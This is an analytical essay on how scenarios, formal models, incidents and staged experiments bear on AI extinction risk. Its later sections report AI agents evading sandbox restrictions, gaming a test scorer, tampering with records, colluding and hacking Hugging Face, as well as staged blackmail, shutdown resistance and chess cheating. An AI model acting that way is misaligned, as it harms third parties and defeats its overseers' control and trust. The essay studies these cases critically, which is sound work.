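*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) gives a useful rule that a model must include whatever the argument being tested depends on. In its example, Alice has built a rocket and says it will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it points at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model could get a great deal wrong and still help to test Bob's argument, but not if it treats the Moon as stationary. The paperclip story is a good enough model for asking whether a disaster requires malice. It is not good enough for asking whether a machine that learned from human writing would care enough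 about people, because it leaves out that learning.

This defends the choice of a silly goal, but not a vivid description of it. In *Capturing the Scientific Imagination*, Salis and Frigg invent a nineteenth-century physicist called Malileo, who distrusts informal reasoning and derives Galileo's result from equations with a variable for the slope of the track. He and Galileo both suppose that the track has no friction. According to Salis and Frigg, the reasoning depends on this supposition and doesn't require a mental picture of the ball. The premise "Suppose a machine has a goal that nobody cares about" would likewise work as well as a description of a factory full of paperclips.

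### Accepting an argument without feeling it

Vividness matters more for people who already accept the argument. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls that when someone mentioned AI risk to him at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later read Bostrom's book, took the argument seriously and went to work in the field, but the danger still didn't feel real. He pictured burning cities when he thought about nuclear war, but almost nothing when he thought about AI. He asked someone in his office how to picture an AI killing everyone, and they said "whirling knives". Another time, he looked at farmland from a bus and wondered whether he was supposed to imagine it covered in computers.

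Carlsmith compares this to knowing that one will die. Almost everyone believes it, but a patient whose doctor gives her a few months to live usually feels she has learned something. He thinks she could have taken much of the lesson to heart earlier, since she always knew she would die. A concrete picture of an AI disaster might have the same effect as the diagnosis on someone who believes a disaster could happen but acts as if it couldn't.

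Carlsmith thinks this lack of feeling can also distort people's estimates. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% (0.05/0.65) if people do build it. When he imagined facing machines that outperformed humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that. He soon more than doubled his overall estimate.

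Carlsmith was right that the two figures had a consequence he hadn't considered. But his fear doesn't show which figure was wrong, or whether the fear was excessive. He raises this problem himself with the example of someone afraid of flying, who knows that a crash will seem much more likely to her once she is on the plane. She would be foolish to raise her estimate in advance. Carlsmith still tends to trust his future self, mainly because he will have seen more of what happens by then.

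That reason doesn't apply to someone who has just read a scenario. Carlsmith's future self will have used the new systems and watched what they do, but the reader has only read a writer's idea of them. If the story makes her more afraid, she is in much the same position as the nervous flyer.

Probability theory limits how much a consistent person can expect her estimate of a risk to grow. Carlsmith explains that she should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that her estimate will rise to *x* times its present level. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance should therefore think it at most 25% likely that she will ever reach 20%. Suppose she knows that a scenario has moved most readers like her from 5% to 20%, and she expects it to do the same to her. Then either her present estimate is too low or she is about to overreact, but the rule doesn't show which.

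Some increases in worry are predictable and reasonable. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a man in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall ahead, and thinks that if there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill him. He therefore puts his chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile downstream will say so. When he travels the mile and sees no sign, his estimate rises to 10%, as he thought it probably would. Nothing he sees on that stretch of river would justify a rise to 50%.

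The strongest argument for a vivid picture is that it changes how bad an event seems without changing how likely it seems. Carlsmith says that a soldier at the front knows what a casualty is better than a journalist does, even if the journalist has the right number of casualties. If so, a reader whose feelings are proportionate should finish a scenario more willing to act on the risk but thinking it about as likely as before. If she also thinks it more likely, she should be able to name the fact or the step in the argument that raised her estimate.

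She could also compare her fear of AI with her reaction to another danger. Suppose she thinks a pandemic is as likely as AI to kill everyone. If she reads equally gripping accounts of both and only the AI frightens her, at least one of her reactions is out of proportion to her beliefs, though she can't learn from this whether the beliefs are right.

Even a proportionate feeling can fail to help the person who has it. Carlsmith warns that making doom vivid isn't always productive. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a reply to his essay, describes how coming to feel such beliefs can harm a person as well as help them.

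### Asking how it would happen

People who ask for a concrete story of an AI disaster may suspect that the abstract argument skips a step. Nintil complains that writers on AI safety have said a lot about whether people will build dangerous AI and little about how it would win. In Yudkowsky's usual sketch, for example, an AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then persuades someone to mix the proteins into a microscopic factory. Spelling out the plan shows that it depends on three things that "a superintelligence would find a way" leaves out: a company that fills the order, a helper who doesn't ask too many questions, and a technology that nobody has built.

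A story in which nothing terrible happens can be just as revealing. Grace describes gaps in the argument for AI risk and follows each with a short sketch of a world in which that gap matters. In one of them, AIs make films, direct traffic and try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan and forecast, but none of them builds nanotechnology to control people's brains, because they behave like someone running a shop and not like a maximizer. Anyone who thinks this world couldn't last has to explain what would turn an AI shop manager into a maximizer. The premise that AIs will pursue goals covers both kinds of machine, so someone who reads only the premise might never notice that this needs explaining. Grace doesn't claim that nobody can fill the gap.

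In *ML systems will have weird failure modes*, Jacob Steinhardt (2022) also thinks that taking thought experiments seriously often reveals future risks. To judge how often, someone would also have to count the imagined risks that never materialized.

Nintil argues that people can foresee the main steps of an AI's plan because they roughly know the laws of physics, even if the exact plan would surprise them. This is a reply to the objection that demanding details is unfair, since a chess beginner can't foresee how a grandmaster will beat him. An AI would need money and computers, would probably hack, bribe and impersonate people to get them, and would eventually need robots or people to do physical work. Someone with this list can start thinking about defences.

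A writer can also hide a gap by telling the story well. If the helper who mixes the proteins has a name, a debt and a sick child, readers may stop wondering whether the factory would work.

Kovarik and colleagues asked what it would take to test the whole argument properly instead of just illustrating it. They studied the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if a machine pursued it to the extreme, and took no position on whether the claim is true. The argument they examined has four steps, and each one limits the kind of model that could test it:

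| Step in the argument | What a model must include | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can specify human values perfectly | Harm and happiness as complicated things, not basic building blocks | A game with two actions, "help" and "harm" |
| A machine with a flawed goal has reason to take the world apart | A world in which almost anything can come apart | An online conference space with fixed furniture |
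| People die as a result | An outcome that represents extinction | A boat-racing game |
| Restrictions on a powerful machine fail | At least one way around them | A copy of the Earth in Minecraft |

They illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. It could persuade a passer-by to work for it, build a helper out of its own spare parts, rub out the chalk, or break its cameras so it can't see the line. The team uses the robot only to explain what the step means, and says it isn't evaluating whether the step is true.

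The model must also be a serious attempt to represent its subject. Chess, for example, should not be used to study a war between medieval kingdoms. For a rigorous proof, the model also has to be simple enough for an excellent team of experts to work out a machine's best strategy. The real world meets every requirement except simplicity. Toy problems are simple enough, but Kovarik and colleagues expect each of the other requirements to make a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be too complicated to solve. The alternative to proof is experiment, which might mean building the dangerous machine. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk of extinction from AI, if it exists.

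They haven't proved that no simple model could meet all the requirements. Their claim also concerns a machine with unlimited power, which may be impossible to build, and they accept that researchers might learn a lot by studying parts of the problem separately.

By these standards, the paperclip story can illustrate how a machine with the wrong goal could kill people by taking their world apart. But it starts with the wrong goal and assumes that nobody stops the machine, so it can't test how close real engineers would get to the right goal or whether someone would intervene. The simplest versions also treat the goal as if it existed outside the universe. A real machine's goal would be in its own hardware, where the machine or somebody else could tamper with it.

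A longer scenario can add engineers, governments and copies of the machine, which makes it look much more like a model that meets the requirements. But the author decides what each of them does, and nobody has calculated, for example, that the government would react too late.

The same limits apply to reassuring examples. A simulation in which a machine stays confined is no evidence of safety if the simulation gave it no way to escape. A small test can still provide evidence about a single step in the argument, such as whether a system will try to avoid being switched off, but it does not test the whole argument. Because companies are building more powerful systems, some of the experimental evidence will come from those systems, whether or not anyone has decided that building them is safe.

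## Scenarios that make predictions, and what events have shown

Some AI scenarios are illustrations, meant only to show that something like the story could happen or how a general argument would work out. Others are forecasts of roughly how events will go, so readers can check them as their dates pass. Critics sometimes fault an illustration for unlikely details that its writer never predicted, and supporters sometimes treat a forecast's early successes as support for an ending that nobody can check yet.

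### The Sable story and its critics

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes an illustrative story about a company that trains an AI called Sable. Sable develops goals that nobody intended, gets copies of itself out of the company's control, gathers resources, and eventually causes the death of everyone on earth. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow this path, but they claim that the outcome is predictable, much as anyone can predict that a lottery ticket will lose without knowing which numbers will win.

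We can safely predict that a lottery ticket will lose because it wins on only one of millions of possible results. Yudkowsky and Soares need a similar reason to think that almost every path ends in disaster, and a story that follows one path can't provide it. Their reason concerns what AIs will want. In a passage that Mechanize quotes, they describe a mature AI's preferences as "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". But preferences can be hard to predict without being dangerous. Very few babies grow up to be murderers, even though nobody can predict what they will enjoy at forty.

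The book supports the claim by comparing AI training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but nobody could have predicted from this that people would love ice cream. Mechanize replies that selection can change only an organism's genes, which contain nothing of what it learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. It thinks upbringing is a better comparison, since someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too. This is a good objection to the analogy with evolution, though the comparison with upbringing is also imperfect, because a child has human instincts that a neural network lacks.

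Three of Mechanize's co-founders, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, wrote its essay, and they have a commercial reason to want the book to be wrong. They complain that the book's main chapter on AI goals spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 on an imaginary AI called Mink, but cites almost no research on real models. The nearest thing to such evidence is a list of six items in the online appendix, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, another that cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

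Yudkowsky and Soares say this behaviour is what one would expect if AIs have alien drives. Mechanize answers that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human. The behaviour fits both theories, so it does little to decide between them, but it does count against the idea that AIs are easy to make nice. An AI with human drives wouldn't necessarily be safe either. A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that a single superintelligent person with selfish preferences could also cause a disaster.

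Mechanize's most serious charge is that nobody can test the book's theory on today's systems. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly, yet they count its misbehaviour as support for their theory. This apparent double standard can be justified. Suppose a conversation goes well 98% of the time if AIs have alien drives and 99% of the time if they don't. A good conversation then lowers the odds of alien drives by only about 1%, while a bad one doubles them.

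A hundred good conversations in a row, however, would cut the odds to about 36% of what they were, if each was a separate test. Mechanize can therefore fairly point to the millions of people who use AIs every day without incident. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that these conversations are not separate tests if a model plays the same friendly role in all of them. They still ought to say how often they would expect to see misbehaviour if they were wrong.

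Another reader on the forum defended the book by saying that some arguments about future systems have to rely on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until the systems are very capable. That is a reasonable defense of arguing without experiments, but it doesn't address Mechanize's other complaint, that the book has too few clear premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that engineers will get only one try. They can test safety measures on an AI too weak to kill everyone, but the measures have to work on one that could. Mechanize replies that power comes in degrees. Microsoft would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and Mechanize expects AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which people can notice problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a related objection with a story about dragons that roast their captors once fully grown, however slowly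 they grew. Mechanize points out that nobody has experience raising dragons. But its own case assumes that people will notice the warning signs in time and act on them.

### AI 2027 and its grades

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is closer to a forecast. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, which fully automates its programming early in 2027 and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In the more famous of its two endings, AI takes over and wipes out humanity.

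Kokotajlo and Lifland launched AI 2027 with a note in which they described the team as "highly uncertain" and hoped that the story would "rhyme with reality". In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a future in detail is valuable even if that version is unlikely. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail.

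Lifland says, though, that the overall timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. A forecaster's median is the date that an event is as likely to come before as after, so even then Kokotajlo gave about even odds that superintelligence would arrive later. The subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* is "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

In that post, Scott Alexander also describes a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the following five years, and says that nearly all of it proved correct. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and an AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both came in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen. The record is impressive, but Alexander helped write *AI 2027* and isn't a neutral judge.

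In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress was as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The scenario's accuracy varied a lot between measures. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's revenue was closer to the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

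The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace is 75%. The team thought this gave computing power too much weight. To its credit, it used a less flattering method, averaging within each category first, and got between 58% and 66%.

A further difficulty is that the forecasters sometimes changed their minds about the starting point. They gave themselves a low grade on how much AI speeds up AI research. A member of the team explained in a reply on Second Thoughts that the grade is low mainly because they now think AI was helping less in early 2025 than they had believed, and less because progress has been slow since. They had also misdrawn a graph of the length of coding task that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. Real progress was 66% as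 fast as the published line, but 104% as fast as the line their forecasting model should have produced.

Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions did well, but some would have come true under almost any theory, so their success gives no reason to prefer the theory behind the scenario. For example, the scenario describes a company that gives its model a written list of goals and rules, which the team admits was already true when it published. Some riskier predictions failed. The team expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and now puts the lead at two months or less.

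The grades imply later dates for superintelligence. In the scenario, it arrives 36 months after the start of 2025. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the same progress would take 36/0.65, or about 55 months, which puts superintelligence in mid-2029. At 75%, the average that counts each prediction equally, it would take 48 months, until the end of 2028. The team expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, so its adjusted version of the 65% estimate has superintelligence arriving in mid-2030.

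### Speed is not takeover

The predictions assigned a pace all concern how fast AI is developing and how much money and hardware companies are putting into it. None of these measurements tests the takeover, which is the part of the scenario that readers remember. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* made a similar point about the scenario's claims on whether its AIs share human goals, writing that nobody can grade a statement that a model is safe until something goes properly wrong.

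Correctly predicting the speed of AI progress can still indirectly support a scenario's ending. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will progress about as fast as in the scenario. She gives a takeover a 20% chance if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5%, or 9.5%. If she then learns that progress is that fast, her estimate should rise to 20%, but no higher without other evidence. A reader who thinks a takeover has a 1% chance at any speed should stay at 1%.

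The grades don't even settle the argument about how fast AI will progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about when AI will match human abilities, because one of them thinks the tests are a weaker measure of real progress. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize. If so, *AI 2027* could have predicted every score correctly and still given Mechanize no reason to accept its timeline.

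A better test needs predictions on which the two sides disagree. A critic of the scenario made some in *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025). The critic expects that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way, and that "nothing particularly scary" will have happened beyond hype-driven scares like those of 2025. The first prediction would count heavily against *AI 2027* if it came true. The second is too vague to grade, as events in July 2026 showed.

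### The attack on Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It was running thousands of AI agents that were supposed to stay off the internet and have no contact with each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had told them to do this, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

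Two staff members of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. By METR's account, they had worked out within hours how to get the right answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check their methods and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. In July, a month before METR's account, Fortune (2026) had reported more simply that the models were looking for answers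 that would help them pass the test, and that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

The two August accounts differ slightly on the agents' motives. OpenAI still describes looking up solutions as a main reason for the incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that the most common reason agents gave for joining was to learn about the scorer, and that some were looking for solutions to their own tasks. Both accounts contradict Fortune's claim that the AI didn't know what it was doing. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part.

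METR inferred these motives from the reasoning that agents wrote down as they worked. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns that researchers disagree about whether such text shows how a model reaches its decisions. In this case the agents' actions support METR's reading, because the agents spent days working on ways to fool the scorer after they had the answers.

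### What the attack does and doesn't support

The attack supports the point that a machine can do harm without malice, since the agents did not need to be hostile to Hugging Face to break into it. The attack also weakens the reply that a clever machine would do what its makers meant because it would understand them. The agents were told to use one particular method, discussed this restriction at length, and went to great trouble to get around it.

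The evidence on instrumental convergence is mixed. Agents with different tasks all sought passwords, internet access and computing power, as the thesis predicts. But some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which a machine that maximized only its own score wouldn't do. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized cooperation came from training in which it had taught agents to work together. If so, the cooperation was a learned habit, which doesn't fit the usual story of a single-minded maximizer.

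The attack isn't a clear example of Bostrom's treacherous turn either, because the agents weren't behaving well in order to gain power later. They tampered with records of their actions, mostly in small trials, but Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people rather than the scorer. In one of the worst cases he describes, an agent wrote a misleading description of a harmful software change. Testers should still worry about a system that can falsify its own records, whatever its reason.

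Their goal was to pass a test that OpenAI had given them, which is not very alien. The attack therefore provides little evidence about whether training could produce a goal as strange as making paperclips.

It is better evidence of how people respond to warnings. OpenAI reports that one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorized message board in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the attack followed within days. Mechanize's argument depends on people noticing problems while AIs are still weak enough to correct. In this case, people noticed some of the problems, responded too slowly to prevent the attack, and then stopped the agents and tightened their controls. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the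 agents got into Hugging Face.

None of this shows that AI could take over the world or would kill anyone. METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as in this case, and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to avoid human control. The post also asks whether a smarter system would have killed a researcher who was about to discover the cheating. That is a new hypothetical based on a real incident, and what happened in the attack doesn't settle it.

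Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, went further in a personal essay that Platformer quotes, writing that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her opinion deserves some weight because she had read far more of the evidence than most people. But her figure is easy to misread as a probability. Someone halfway up a mountain doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance of reaching the top, because the second half may be much steeper. Cotra expects capabilities to advance very quickly, and readers who don't will draw a less alarming conclusion from the same facts.

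### How a real case can mislead

A real event provides evidence that an invented story can't, but a vivid one can still distort people's judgment. Tversky and Kahneman described flood-plain managers who treated the worst recent flood as the worst possible. Similarly, people who have read about the attack may picture AI disasters as break-ins and overlook slower or less dramatic ones. OpenAI says future incidents may not look like this one.

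Retelling can also turn a real event into a caricature. Pueyo's *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All* describes a "rogue AI" that overpowers a guard, breaks out and attacks Hugging Face. METR found hundreds of agents that shared discoveries, got in each other's way and sometimes argued about ethics. A single escaping villain is easier to follow, but it makes the event look much more like the Sable story than it was. The title also brings in the death of everyone, which was not part of the event. When further details of misbehaviour at OpenAI emerged, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called them "the stuff of sci-fi". People inclined to dismiss the subject could easily take that phrase as a reason not to believe the details.

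Anecdotes from such a large event depend heavily on who selects them. The METR team had six days on site and about 1,300 records of agents at work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. To find the important passages, it relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The team warns that these reviewing agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They may have made the deception look more innocent, or the teamwork more impressive, than it was.

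The percentage of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the number was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. The higher figure suggests that nearly any agent that found the others would help them, while the lower one measures how often agents across the whole test joined the attack. A reader who hears only one of these figures may be far too alarmed or far too calm.

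### Staged demonstrations

Researchers can see how AI systems misbehave without waiting for an accident, by putting a model in an invented situation and recording what it does. Such a staged demonstration is better evidence than a story in which the writer decides how the machine responds, because the model's response is real.

In Anthropic's famous blackmail demonstration of 2025, as Summerfield and colleagues describe it, the model plays an assistant pursuing an objective for a company. It learns from an email that an employee who may get in the way of that objective is having an affair. In some runs, it uses the affair to blackmail him. Yudkowsky and Soares include blackmail by a Claude model in their list of evidence.

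Summerfield and his colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, think much of this research repeats the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1970s. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs, once saw a swan and signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as an invented phrase, but nobody had counted how often she combined signs meaninglessly. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. Nim's longest sequence was 16 signs begging for an orange, and Terrace found that the trainers had been prompting him without realizing it.

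The team finds a similar reliance on anecdotes in research on AI "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues goals that people don't want it to have. One widely repeated story is that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely told him it was blind so that he would solve a puzzle meant to keep out robots. Retellings tend to omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and, because the model couldn't browse the web, did the browsing for it.

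Summerfield and colleagues object to how the blackmail study was staged. The researchers who ran it acknowledged that they had closed off other ways for the model to reach its objective and had put it under strong pressure. A model in that position may be completing the story its prompt seems to call for. Summerfield and colleagues compare it to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show how he behaves at home.

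The comparison is fair to the model but less reassuring than it sounds. Unlike a stage actor, an AI with access to a real email account could do real damage while playing a part. If ordinary office emails can sometimes lead a model to act as a blackmailer, employers need to know that, whether or not the model has desires. The demonstration doesn't show how often this would happen in an office that wasn't designed to produce it.

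The team also objects to saying that models want, understand or pretend. This wording may matter less to the public than the team fears, since Hou and colleagues found that it hardly affected opinions. However, people who read alarming articles used more human terms when they described AI afterwards. The events in such articles may do more than the vocabulary to make readers think of AI as a person.

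Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the risk seriously. The attack on Hugging Face, a year after their paper appeared, answers part of their criticism, because nobody had scripted the agents to break into another company. But the agents had been told to hack something in the test, many of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had left out safeguards that it uses for the public. The agents may also have taken messages from other agents as instructions. Instruction-following, which Summerfield and colleagues prefer as an explanation for some staged experiments, is therefore still part of the explanation here.

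### What rates and comparisons add

A single case of blackmail shows that a model can do it. A *rate* shows how often it does so in a given situation, and a *comparison condition*, which changes one feature of the situation, helps show why. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a model told both to finish a task and to shut itself down. If it sometimes keeps working, that isn't enough to show that it is trying to survive, because a model told to recommend one dessert, and given information that another is better, might waver just as often. If it did, the shutdown result would show only that models are inconsistent when their instructions conflict.

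The same approach could test the blackmail result. One explanation is that the model blackmails people to protect its objective. Another is that it picks up the cues of a blackmail plot and plays along. The table gives invented numbers of blackmail attempts in 100 runs under each explanation:

| Version of the test | Protecting its objective | Following cues |
|---|---|---|
| The employee threatens the objective, and the affair is prominent | 40 | 40 |
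| The affair is prominent, but nothing threatens the objective | 2 | 35 |
| The employee threatens the objective, but the affair is buried among hundreds of dull emails | 35 | 5 |

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by running either of the other two versions, but not by rerunning the original. A fourth version, in which the model could also object to the employee's plan through a proper channel, would show how much the result depended on the lack of alternatives.

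Researchers also have to decide what to count. In one study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, models played chess against a much stronger program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is hard to explain as anything but cheating. The study's definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but a bad player makes unexpected moves too.

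OpenAI's figures on the Hugging Face attack show how useful a comparison can be. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This suggests that the trouble started mostly with agents that were stuck, which engineers could address by, for example, rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible.

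OpenAI later built a test of how often a model breaks into computer systems during this kind of work. It found that the rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has an interest in that result, and "could" suggests the drop was not always so large. If the result is correct, the attack was a poor guide to how the same model would behave for customers.

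A low failure rate isn't enough to make a system safe, however, because the number of failures also depends on how often people use it. If a model broke into other systems in 5% of test runs and the public setup cut this by a factor of 100, the rate would be 1 in 2,000, or about 500 break-ins in a million runs.
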